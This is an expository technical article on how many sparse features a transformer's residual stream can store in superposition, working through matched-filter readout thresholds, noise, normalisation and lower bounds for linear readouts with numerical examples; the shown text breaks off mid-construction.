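# How Many Sparse Features a Residual Stream Can Store, and How the Decoder Changes the Answer

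## Sparse features stored as directions in a residual stream

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at one token position is the residual stream, and its number of dimensions, the width d, normally stays the same across layers. The residual stream appears to carry information about many more properties of the text than it has dimensions. High-dimensional geometry limits how many it can carry, and the limit depends heavily on the method used to read the properties back out.

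Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix, and writes to it by adding another vector. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. *Talking Heads* documents a case in GPT-2, where some layers write features into a small subspace of the stream that later layers read from.

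The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons that can write to it. A single MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension can have written to the stream. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists the widths of many models, including 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3.

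### Features and the storage model

A feature is a property of the input that has a numerical value, such as whether the text is a question or how strongly it concerns dogs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as any function from texts to numbers, so features exist independently of any model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, rejected such a broad definition because it admits arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The choice of definition matters a lot when counting features in a real model, but for the geometry we need only a list of m features and their values z₁, …, zₘ on a given input.

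The storage model gives each feature i a feature direction aᵢ, a vector with d entries, here always of length 1. When the feature has value zᵢ, the network adds zᵢaᵢ to the stream. The activation vector h is the sum:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ = Az

The dictionary A is a matrix with d rows and m columns, one column per feature. The vector z has m entries, at most k of them nonzero, because any one passage expresses only a few of the things a text could express. The support is the set of active features. Real activations also contain parts that the listed features don't capture, which some papers represent with a noise term.

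Whether a text is sarcastic is a complicated function of its words. The model assumes linearity only in the last step, where the network records the result by adding a multiple of a fixed vector. A memory could instead store the k largest values with their index numbers, which takes a number of dimensions proportional to k. But as Vompa (2026) points out in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, a slight error in an index then returns a different feature altogether. Storing features as a sum of directions is more tolerant, since small errors shift the readings only slightly.

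Superposition means storing more recoverable features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced it in toy models, small networks trained on synthetic sparse data, and conjectured that large networks do the same. Superposition differs from the better-known observation that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which two features are stored along two perpendicular axes. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the directions remain perpendicular and so do not overlap. The individual coordinates of a residual stream have no special status anyway, because one could rotate the stream and adjust the matrices around it without changing the model's behaviour.

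### Writing two features and reading them back

Take a stream of width d = 4 and store m = 5 features in it. The first four feature directions are the coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. The fifth is a₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½), which also has length 1 and has a dot product of ½ with each of the others. Suppose a text activates feature 1 with value 1 and feature 5 with value 0.6. The stream then holds

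h = (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.6 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (1.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3)

We read feature 1 by taking the dot product of h with a₁, which gives 1.3 instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.3 is interference from feature 5, whose direction overlaps with a₁ (0.6 × ½). The reading for feature 5 is 1.1, of which 0.6 is signal and 0.5 is interference. The reading for each of the three inactive features is 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would correctly identify the two active features, but their values would still be far off.

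Now let features 1 and 2 be active instead, both with value 1, so that h = (1, 1, 0, 0). The readings for features 1 and 2 are exactly 1, as they should be. The reading for feature 5 is also 1, although feature 5 is inactive, so no threshold can distinguish this case from feature 5 being active alone with value 1. Replacing a₅ with another readout vector doesn't fix this. The first four directions add up to 2a₅, so for any readout vector, the reading from feature 5 alone is the average of the reading from features 1 and 2 together and the reading from features 3 and 4 together. At least one of those pairs must therefore give a reading at least as high as feature 5 alone does.

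With these five directions, however, only one combination of two or fewer features produces (1, 1, 0, 0), and the same holds for every other activation that two features can produce. A procedure that searches for the sparsest combination therefore recovers the features where a dot product cannot.

### Representation and accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate two claims that earlier work had tended to run together. Linear representation is the claim that h = Az, and it concerns how features enter the stream. Linear accessibility concerns how they come out: for each feature there is a readout direction bᵢ such that the dot product bᵢ · h lies within a tolerance ε of zᵢ, for all the inputs under consideration. Under linear representation that dot product equals

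bᵢ · h = zᵢ (bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum over all j ≠ i of zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ)

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Reading feature i accurately therefore requires bᵢ · aᵢ to be close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ to be small for j ≠ i. This does not directly require the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature in a plane. Suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The readout direction (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 on cat and 0 on happy, while (0, 1.25) gives 0 on cat and 1 on happy. Such exact readout is impossible for all features once m exceeds d, because the m × m table of products bᵢ · aⱼ has rank at most d and so cannot have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Some interference must then remain, and the question is how much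 of it adds up on a given input.

In the four-dimensional example, the features are stored linearly, but no dot product reliably detects the fifth feature on inputs with two active features. So the claim in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", because a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in a single step, does not always hold. To guarantee a correct readout for every input with up to k active features, the width must grow roughly with k² if the readout is linear, but only roughly with k if any decoder is allowed.

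Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature direction to its activations, relies on linear representation. Linear probes, which train a readout direction for a named property, rely on accessibility. Papers use these terms differently. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), an influential 2024 paper by Hänni and colleagues calls features "linearly represented" when a suitable readout exists, which this report calls accessibility.

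### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually orthogonal, but far more can be almost orthogonal. Two unit vectors are almost orthogonal here if their dot product lies between −μ and μ. For μ = 0.1, the angle between them can range from about 84 to 96 degrees.

Allowing small nonzero dot products doesn't let more vectors fit in a plane, but it does in high dimensions, where choosing vectors at random is enough. If coin flips set each of a vector's d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d, the dot product of two such vectors is an average of d independent signs, which mostly cancel. The chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2), a standard bound that Garg and colleagues use. Among m vectors there are about m²/2 pairs, so a collection in which no pair exceeds μ exists as long as m stays below roughly exp(dμ²/4), which is exponential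 in the width d.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives the same result by a different argument. Under the lemma, a set of points can be mapped into d dimensions with all squared distances preserved to within a relative error δ, and d need only grow with the logarithm of the number of points. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) applies this to M perpendicular unit vectors together with the origin. Because the map nearly preserves each vector's distance to the origin, it nearly preserves the vectors' lengths, and lengths and distances together determine the dot products. Once the mapped vectors are rescaled to length 1, their pairwise dot products are at most 2δ/(1 − δ) in absolute value.

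"Exponential" can mislead at realistic widths, because the exponent contains μ². The random-sign bound guarantees the following numbers of directions:

| Width d | Overlap at most 0.1 | Overlap at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2 small) | 6 | about 2,200 |
| 4,096 (LLaMA-2 7B) | about 28,000 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 2 × 10⁵³ |

The first entry is lower than the 768 exactly perpendicular directions that 768 dimensions can hold. Luisto likewise warns that such results tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. The entries are guaranteed minimums, and the best arrangements hold more directions. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the token embeddings of dozens of open models and found them packed much more efficiently than the standard lemma predicts.

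Guha uses the phrase "representational capacity" for an upper bound on the number of distinguishable directions. This bound is worth estimating, but it doesn't show whether a decoder can recover the features, because the stream holds sums of directions, and the pairwise angles between directions don't determine whether their sums can be told apart. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, which is as spread out as three directions in a plane can be, yet they add up to zero. A text with all three features equally active therefore produces the same activation as a text with none, and no decoder can distinguish the two.

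At larger scale, the problem is that small overlaps can add up. Suppose the residual stream has d = 4,096 dimensions, all overlaps are at most 0.1, and 20 features are active with value 1. If each of them overlapped with some inactive feature by 0.1 with the same sign, that feature would read 2.0, twice the signal of an active feature. This is very unlikely for random directions, because the typical overlap is 1/√d, about 0.016, and the contributions partly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the interference on one reading is then of order √(k/d) for k active features, which is about 0.07 here. The same number of active features can therefore cause little interference or overwhelm the signal, depending on which features are active.

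### Three choices behind any capacity claim

A statement like "d dimensions can store m features, k at a time" is therefore incomplete. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that appear in discussions of capacity, and note that bounds that seem to conflict often differ in the decoder, the input distribution, or the permitted error.

The choice of decoder can matter even in one dimension. Two features, z₁ and z₂, each either 0 or 1, can be stored in a single number, h = z₁ − z₂. A nonlinear decoder can estimate z₁ as max(h, 0) and z₂ as max(−h, 0). It fails only when both features are active and cancel. If each is active independently with probability 1 percent, this decoder leaves about 1 percent of each feature's variance unexplained. The best linear decoder leaves half unexplained, however rare the features are.

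A typical-input guarantee means that decoding succeeds with high probability when the active set is chosen independently of the dictionary. An every-input guarantee covers all possible sets of k features, which number more than 10⁸¹ with 100,000 features and 20 active. For the plain dot-product readout, Vompa shows that a width of order k log m suffices in the typical case, while the known construction for every input uses order k² log m. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) also prove separate theorems for random and worst-case active sets.

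The typical case assumes independence, so it may or may not be realistic. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together and may well have similar directions. Training shapes both the dictionary and the co-occurrences, so interference could be milder or harsher than in the random case.

There are three main ways to specify the permitted error. The first requires every feature's estimate to lie within ε of its true value. The second requires only the correct support, which the threshold achieved in the first four-dimensional example despite value errors of 0.3 and 0.5. The third bounds the average squared error over inputs, which allows large errors on rare inputs. The one-dimensional code scores very well on this measure, although it decodes every input with both features active as if neither were.

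Similar success criteria can require different widths. Li and colleagues studied threshold units that each compute whether a given pair of features is active, for all pairs at once, in a random dictionary. With the threshold at the midpoint, making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish requires a width of about 16k log m. Making all outputs correct with probability approaching one requires about 8k log m, in the limit where log k is negligible beside log m. The widths differ because a rare unlucky draw produces many errors at once, which raises the average number of errors without making failure any more common.

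The main decoders for the residual stream range from a single dot product to iterative algorithms. The matched filter takes the dot product of h with each feature's own direction and usually applies a threshold. A corrected linear readout uses other directions, chosen to cancel part of the interference. A ReLU readout adds a bias to each dot product and sets negative results to zero, which can remove small interference, though it also affects the true values. L1 minimisation finds the z with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy Az = h. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches h, subtracts the best fit to h from all the directions picked so far, and repeats on the remainder. Iterative hard thresholding uses the remainder to correct all the estimates together, keeps the k largest, and repeats. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild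 activations from a few learned directions. Its encoder usually estimates the feature values in one step, and its training also has to find the dictionary.

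## Reading with a matched filter on typical inputs

The matched filter reads each feature with one dot product and a cutoff, so the reading includes all the interference from the other active features. For random directions, we can calculate the typical size of that interference, and from this how many active features the readout can handle.

Suppose the m feature directions are independent random unit vectors, and k features, chosen independently of the directions, are active with value 1. This is the typical-input case, whereas a guarantee for every input requires a width of order k².

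### The error of a single reading

The dot product of two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 0, because each vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Its variance is 1/d, because the squares of a random unit vector's dot products with d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average.

If feature i is inactive, its reading is the sum of k such dot products, one for each active feature. They are independent, so their variances add, and the reading has mean 0 and variance k/d. If feature i is active, one of the k terms is aᵢ · aᵢ = 1 and the other k − 1 are interference, so the reading has mean 1 and variance (k − 1)/d. In both cases the standard deviation is close to √(k/d) unless k is very small. A sum of many small independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution, so the standard deviation also determines how often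 larger errors occur.

The number of stored features m does not appear in this calculation. Adding inactive features does not make any individual reading worse, but it increases the number of readings that could be wrong.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an exact version in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. They draw every entry of every direction from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so the lengths vary slightly around 1, which raises the variance of an active reading to (k + 1)/d. The inactive directions play no part in forming h, so once h is fixed, the inactive readings are independent normal values with spread ‖h‖/√d, where ‖h‖ is the length of h (about √k). The active readings are not quite independent, because the active directions add up to h and their readings must therefore add up to exactly ‖h‖².

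### A worked case with 50 active features

For a width of d = 4,096, with m = 1,000,000 stored features and k = 50 active ones, the spread is √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. About two thirds of the inactive features give readings between −0.11 and 0.11, and about two thirds of the active ones give readings between 0.89 and 1.11.

A cutoff of 0.5 looks safe, since it lies 4.5 standard deviations above the inactive mean. A normal value exceeds that level only about three times in a million. But there are 999,950 inactive features, so on average three of them exceed the cutoff on every input. Missed features, on the other hand, occur on only about one input in 8,000, because only 50 readings could fall below the cutoff. A higher cutoff therefore gives a much better balance, as the normal approximation shows:

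| Cutoff | Inactive features above it, per input | Active features below it, per input | Inputs read without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.0001 | 5% |
| 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 72% |
| 0.62 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 98% |
| 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 86% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.62 increases the share of inputs read perfectly from 5 to 98 percent, with the same stream and the same dot products.

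### The sharp threshold

The smallest width at which some cutoff works depends on the largest inactive reading and the smallest active one. A normal value exceeds its mean by more than t standard deviations with probability roughly exp(−t²/2). Among n independent values, the expected number that do so is about n·exp(−t²/2), which falls to 1 at t = √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. The largest of the n values is therefore close to √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large.

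For the m − k inactive features and the k active ones this gives

largest inactive reading ≈ √(k/d) · √(2 log(m − k))

smallest active reading ≈ 1 − √(k/d) · √(2 log k)

A cutoff can separate the two groups if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Rearranging for d gives the condition

d > 2k (√log k + √log(m − k))²

Li and colleagues proved that this threshold is sharp in the limit where k and m/k both grow without bound. With probability approaching one, a suitable shared cutoff reads all m features correctly if the width exceeds the threshold by any fixed percentage, and every shared cutoff fails if the width falls short by any fixed percentage. Below the threshold, the expected number of errors also grows without bound for readouts that give each feature its own vector and cutoff, chosen using only that feature's direction. A linear readout that does better must therefore use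 the directions of other features.

In the worked case the threshold is 3,243 dimensions, so a width of 4,096 is enough. By the same formula, 4,096 dimensions can handle about 62 active features out of a million. The threshold is much more sensitive to the number of active features than to the number stored. For k = 50, storing ten million features instead of one million raises it by only 11 percent, to about 3,590, whereas doubling the number of active features to 100 raises it to about 6,870.

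The formula gives a conservative threshold at these sizes, because √(2 log n) overstates the largest of n values when n is moderate. For a million values it gives 5.26 standard deviations, but on average one value in a million exceeds 4.75. For 50 values the corresponding figures are 2.80 and 2.05. Using the smaller numbers lowers the threshold to about 2,300 dimensions, and the transition around it is gradual. Under the normal approximation with the best cutoff, the readout is perfect on about 15 percent of inputs at a width of 2,300, 82 percent at 3,243 and 98 percent at 4,096.

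Li and colleagues also ran simulations, using their exact law to draw the k active readings and only the few most extreme inactive ones. This let them use very large values of m without constructing a dictionary. With 1,024 active features out of about 10¹², the readout was entirely correct on 4,056 of 4,096 draws at a width of about 1.5 times the threshold with this finite-size correction. This confirms the calculation for random directions but does not test whether a trained model's directions behave like random ones.

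The sharp threshold was partly known long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *On-Off Random Access Channels*, Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2009) studied how a radio receiver can identify which of many users are transmitting. Each user has a random codeword and the receiver gets the sum of the active ones, which is the storage model h = Az with users in place of features. Fletcher and colleagues derived a sufficient condition for the matched filter, which engineers call "single-user detection" in this setting, and it contains the same squared sum of two square roots. Their signals are complex-valued, so each dimension carries two real numbers. With equal signal strengths and no noise, doubling their width for real signals gives exactly the expression above. Li and colleagues added the proof that a smaller width fails.

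### The cost of a cutoff at one half

A cutoff of one half is the natural choice if inactive features read 0 and active ones read 1. It allows both groups an error of 0.5, although the inactive group is far larger and so has far more extreme readings. The largest inactive reading must now stay below one half:

√(k/d) · √(2 log(m − k)) < ½, or d > 8k log(m − k)

The active features meet their own condition automatically because there are fewer of them. The worked case requires 5,526 dimensions, 70 percent more than with the best cutoff. Equivalently, 4,096 dimensions are enough for only 37 active features instead of 62.

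The penalty depends on how sparse the inputs are. If log k is negligible beside log m, the best cutoff needs about 2k log m dimensions and the midpoint needs four times as many. If log k and log m are nearly equal, the two groups have similar extremes and the midpoint costs almost nothing extra. At the threshold, the best cutoff is

√log(m − k) / (√log k + √log(m − k))

which is 0.65 in the worked case. To set it, one needs a rough idea of k and m, but since both enter through the square roots of logarithms, the idea can be very rough. A decoder that knows k exactly can instead keep the k largest readings and do without a cutoff.

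With single features, requiring the expected number of errors to vanish also gives the same threshold as requiring an entirely correct readout. Given h, the inactive readings are independent and each affects only one decision, so if the average number of false positives is μ, the chance of having none is about exp(−μ). Moving from just below the threshold to just above it reduces μ from a large value to nearly 0, which raises this chance from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The two criteria have different thresholds when units detect pairs of features, because a single unusually high reading can cause errors in every pair that contains it, so errors occur in clusters.

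### An explicit bound for finite sizes

The sharp threshold applies in a limit and concerns only which features are active. Vompa proved a bound that holds at any finite size and also covers the active features' values. The directions are again random unit vectors, but the active values can be any numbers between −1 and 1 that do not depend on the directions.

The proof starts from the dot product U of two random directions and shows that the average of exp(λU) is at most exp(λ²/2d) for every number λ. For a sum of k independent interference terms, these averages multiply. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then turns the product into a bound on large interference. With the best choice of λ, the probability that the interference on one reading reaches ε in size is at most 2exp(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over all m readings, and requiring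 the total to be at most δ, gives

d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ) / ε²

At this width, all m readings lie within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ.

With ε = ½ the bound becomes 8k ln(2m/δ), which has the same leading constant as the midpoint cutoff, because a cutoff at one half requires this tolerance on both sides. For 50 active features out of a million and a failure probability of 1 percent, the bound requires about 7,650 dimensions. With ε = 0.1 it requires about 191,000. Accurate values thus require far more dimensions than a correct list of active features. This difference is not an artefact of the bound, since the typical error of a reading is √(k/d), and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000 dimensions per active feature. At a width of 4,096, the matched filter can identify 50 active features on nearly every input, but it gets their values wrong by about 11 percent.

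The failure probability δ is an average over random dictionaries and random inputs, whereas a trained model uses one dictionary for every input. Because the average is δ, at most one dictionary in ten can have a failure rate above 10δ. Most random dictionaries therefore work for nearly all active sets, although each may fail badly on some.

### Noise and the simulations

Vompa also allows for random noise in the activation that is independent of the features, with a scale σ in each coordinate. A readout direction has length 1, so the noise in a reading also has a scale of about σ, whatever the width. The proof reserves a fraction α of the tolerance ε for noise and leaves the rest for interference. The interference condition becomes

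d ≥ 2k ln(2m/δ₁) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

and the noise must satisfy σ ≤ C·αε / √ln(2m/δ₂), where C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the failure probabilities for interference and noise. The tolerable noise therefore shrinks as more features are stored, but only with the square root of a logarithm.

Splitting the tolerance in this way is convenient for a proof, but reserving half of it for noise quadruples the required width. This is wasteful because, in practice, noise and interference rarely reach their extremes on the same reading. Since they are independent, their variances add, and a reading's spread is √(k/d + σ²). In the worked case, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per coordinate raises the spread only from 0.110 to 0.121. Vompa calls this "budget borrowing", since either source of error can use whatever tolerance the other leaves.

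Vompa tested how tight the noiseless theory is by simulating dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 2 to 24 features active at value 1. The tolerance ε ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Every combination had 40,000 trials, and a trial failed if any reading missed its true value by more than ε. Vompa compared the observed failure rates with a prediction based on the tail of the normal distribution, using only combinations with at least 100 failures. This cutoff limited the sampling error of each rate to about 10 percent and made 0.25 percent the lowest failure rate in the comparison.

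As failures became rarer, the observed rate converged to the normal prediction. The main exception was k = 2, where the two active features interfere through the same dot product, so the prediction counts one failure twice. The main runs used random-sign entries, and dictionaries with normal or Laplace entries gave similar results. The proved bound is more conservative than the normal prediction. For the worked case at a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of one half, the bound on the failure probability is 71, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The normal approximation gives about six readings per input outside the tolerance, half of them too high and half too low.

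The simulations therefore support using the normal approximation to estimate the width at which failures become rare. But they used random directions and much smaller dictionaries than a language model is likely to have.

### Rescaling the residual stream

Many transformers rescale the stream's vector before a layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which always gives it a length of √d, even though the unscaled vector grows with k. The rescaling does not change the ratio of signal to interference because, as Vompa points out, dividing h by a number divides every dot product with h by the same number.

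Rescaling does change the effect of a fixed cutoff. The spread of the inactive readings is ‖h‖/√d, so after RMSNorm it is 1, however many features are active. In the worked case, active features now read about √(4,096/50), or 9.05, and the largest of the million inactive readings is typically about 4.75. If k rises, the spread of the inactive readings stays the same and the active readings shrink towards them. A layer with a fixed bias can therefore keep its false-positive rate steady as k varies, but it misses more features when k is large. Without normalisation, the same bias would produce more false positives as k grew. The detector that Fletcher and colleagues analysed for radio signals has the same property, since it divides each squared dot product by the squared length of the received signal.

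RMSNorm layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. These gains can differ between coordinates, so they can change the angles between directions. If we treat the gains as part of the matrix that reads the stream, the argument above applies to the remaining step, division by the RMS.

### Active features of different sizes

So far all active features have had the value 1. If the values differ, each active feature j contributes zⱼ²/d to the variance of every other reading. An inactive feature then reads 0 with a spread of ‖z‖/√d, where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared activations. All readings face almost the same interference, but a weak feature has less signal with which to overcome it. Repeating the earlier derivation with the smallest active value z_min in place of 1 gives

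d > 2 (‖z‖² / z_min²) (√log k + √log(m − k))²

The ratio ‖z‖²/z_min² takes the place of k. It equals k when all active features have the same size, and is larger otherwise.

Suppose one of the 50 active features in the worked case has the value 10 and the other 49 still have the value 1. The strong feature contributes 100 to the total squared activation, as much as 100 ordinary features, so the total rises from 50 to 149. The required width rises from 3,243 to about 9,700. After RMSNorm, the reading for an ordinary feature falls from 9.05 to about 5.2, barely above the largest inactive readings at 4.75. The readings have a spread of 1 around these values, so the two groups overlap. The matched filter still finds the strong feature easily, but it can no longer identify all the others.

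This can happen without a dominant feature. If 25 features have the value 1 and 25 have the value 0.2, the total squared activation is 26, about half of what it was. But the smallest squared activation is 0.04, so the ratio is 650 and the formula gives a required width of about 42,000.

Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, proved a condition of this kind for a decoder that keeps the k readings largest in absolute value. They express the inequality of sizes as the minimum-to-average ratio (MAR), which is the smallest squared activation divided by the average squared activation of the active features. They also include noise, through the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the total energy of the signal divided by that of the noise. In the notation used here, their sufficient width is

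d > 8 · (1 + SNR)/(MAR · SNR) · k log(m − k)

Without noise this becomes (8/MAR) k log(m − k), where k/MAR is the same ratio ‖z‖²/z_min² as before. For equal activations it is 8k log(m − k), which matches the result for a cutoff at one half only by coincidence. A decoder that keeps the k largest readings has no fixed cutoff and succeeds above the sharp threshold. The constant here is larger because the proof allows for errors in the active readings as extreme as those in the much larger inactive group. The later paper on radio channels refined this step.

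In simulations with 100 features, up to 20 of them active, the predicted width was close to the width at which the success rate fell below about 99.5 percent. The simulations covered three noise levels and MAR values of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, with 1,000 trials per setting. The condition therefore gives a safe estimate of the width at which the readout becomes reliable, and failures become common only at smaller widths.

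Noise multiplies the width the matched filter needs by (1 + SNR)/SNR, so the filter gains little from a cleaner stream. At an SNR of 1 this factor is 2, and removing all the noise would halve the required width. At an SNR of 10 it is 1.1, and removing the noise would reduce the width by only 9 percent. The remaining errors come from interference within the signal itself, which Fletcher and colleagues call "self-noise" in the radio paper. Making all activations larger doesn't remove these errors, because the interference grows in proportion.

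Radio engineers call the problem of unequal strengths the near-far effect, in which a transmitter close to the receiver drowns out a distant one. Where they can, they adjust the transmitters' power so that all signals arrive equally strong. A network could in principle learn to equalise its features' strengths in a similar way, but a feature's strength often carries information, such as how strongly a text concerns dogs, and equalising would erase that information.

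When activations are unequal, however, the matched filter loses the weak features first and keeps the strong ones. If we set the cutoff at the level of the largest inactive readings, a feature with value z exceeds it more often than not when

z² / ‖z‖² > 2 log(m − k) / d

The left side is roughly the feature's share of the squared length of the stream's vector. With a million features and 4,096 dimensions, the right side is about 0.7 percent. If 50 equally strong features are active, each has a share of 2 percent, which is well above this level. Since the shares add up to 100 percent, at most about 148 features can exceed it at once.

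## Linear readouts that must work on every sparse input

For typical inputs, the width that a matched filter needs grows in proportion to k, because the active features are chosen independently of the dictionary. A guarantee for every input must also cover the worst choice of active features, which requires the width to grow roughly with k². Garg and colleagues proved this for every linear readout in a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory.

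### The problem and its two bounds

The task is to find a dictionary A and a matrix B of readout directions, both with d rows and m columns, such that

|bᵢ · Az − zᵢ| < ε for every feature i

for every vector z that has at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. The same pair of matrices must serve all these inputs. Garg and colleagues ask for the smallest width d at which such a pair exists, and prove two bounds:

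- A width of order k² log m / ε² is enough.
- A width of order (k² / log k) · log(m/k) is necessary, for a fixed tolerance ε.

The bounds differ by a factor of about log k. For a fixed number of active features k, both allow the total number of features m to grow exponentially with the width d, so superposition is still possible under the stricter requirement. But k can grow only roughly as √d. A nonlinear decoder needs only order k log(m/k) dimensions for the same inputs.

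The lower bound requires ε > √5 · k^1.5 / √m, or equivalently m > 5k³/ε². The tolerance ε must also be below 1, because otherwise a readout that always gives 0 would be accurate enough. Garg and colleagues consider the condition on m mild because they expect k to be of order log m. But with 50 active features and a tolerance of one half, m must exceed 2.5 million, and the worked case used so far has only a million stored features. Their version of the bound for features that are either on or off does cover that case.

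### Why order k² dimensions are enough

The proof of the upper bound uses the matched filter, so B = A. Suppose all feature directions have length 1 and every pair has a dot product smaller than ε/k in absolute value. The interference on a reading is then a sum of at most k terms, each smaller than ε/k in absolute value, so it is below ε. This holds whichever features are active.

Such directions exist if the width is large enough. By the random-sign bound, m directions with all overlaps below μ exist once d exceeds 4 ln m / μ². Setting μ = ε/k gives

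d > 4k² ln m / ε²

The square appears because the overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√d. Making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

For 50 active features out of a million and a tolerance of one half, the formula gives about 553,000 dimensions. Giving each feature its own dimension would take a million, so superposition saves less than half. At a width of 4,096, the same formula guarantees correct readings for only four active features.

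### Why nearly k² dimensions are necessary

Showing that crowded feature directions must overlap would prove a lower bound for the matched filter but not for other readouts, which can tolerate overlap, as in the example of "cat" and "happy". Garg and colleagues instead study the m × m table C = BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is the response of readout i to feature j.

The table must satisfy two requirements. When feature i alone is active with value 1, its reading must be close to 1, so each diagonal entry must lie within ε of 1. When k other features are active with value 1, the reading for feature i must be close to 0, so the sum of any k off-diagonal entries in row i must be less than ε in absolute value. C has rank at most d for any choice of A and B. The proof shows that if d is too small, some row contains k off-diagonal entries that have the same sign and exceed ε/k in absolute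 value, which violates the second requirement.

The proof starts from a theorem that the mathematician Noga Alon published in 2003. Take an n × n table with ones on the diagonal and all other entries smaller than η in size, where η lies between 1/√n and ½. Its rank must be at least of order

log n / (η² log(1/η))

The proof starts with a symmetric table, whose rank is at least the square of its diagonal sum divided by the sum of all its squared entries. If η = 1/√n, the diagonal adds up to n and the squared entries to less than 2n, so the rank is at least n/2. For a larger η, we can raise every entry to a power t. The diagonal entries remain 1, the others shrink to at most ηᵗ, and if the original table has rank d, the new one has rank at most the binomial coefficient "d + t choose t". Choosing t so that ηᵗ is about 1/√n and applying the n/2 bound to the new table gives the theorem. If the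 original table isn't symmetric, we can first average it with its transpose, which at most doubles the rank.

The diagonal entries of C are only close to 1, but dividing each row by its diagonal entry makes them exactly 1 without changing the rank. If we then apply the theorem to all of C with η close to ε/k, a small width implies only that at least one off-diagonal entry is large. This is not enough, because a single response of size ε/k does no harm.

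Garg and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to smaller tables, each containing only the rows and columns for a group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. Each smaller table still has rank at most d. If d is below order (k² / log k) · log(m/k), every such group must contain two features such that the readout for one responds to the other by more than ε/k. The condition on m comes from this step, because Alon's theorem applies only when ε/k is larger than 1/√r.

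We draw a graph with one point per feature and connect two points if their features interfere in this way. Every group of r points contains at least one connection, so Turán's theorem implies that the graph has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 connections, which here equals 2km. Each connection corresponds to at least one large entry in C, so the m rows contain at least 2km large entries, and some row has at least 2k. At least k of those have the same sign. Activating the corresponding k features with value 1 moves the reading of an inactive feature by more than ε, which contradicts the guarantee.

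With a million features and k = 50, the groups have about 4,975 members. If every group of that size contains an interfering pair, there are at least 100 million interfering pairs, so at least one readout responds noticeably to 100 or more other features, and the adversary needs only 50.

Since the inputs can be negative, the adversary could flip the sign of individual contributions, so k large entries of any sign would be enough. Garg and colleagues choose entries with the same sign, which gives a stronger result that holds even if features can't be negative. The proof doesn't specify the constant in Alon's theorem, so it shows how the required width grows but doesn't give the width for a particular model.

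### Separate readout directions

The lower bound depends only on the rank of BᵀA, so it still holds when the readout directions are chosen separately from the feature directions. A readout can cancel the interference from some features, but d dimensions are too few to cancel it from all of them.

Separate readouts do allow some surprising geometry. A slightly simplified version of the construction by Garg and colleagues starts from nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₘ and adds two dimensions to the space, with unit vectors u and v along them. Then set

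aᵢ = cᵢ + λu and bᵢ = cᵢ + λv

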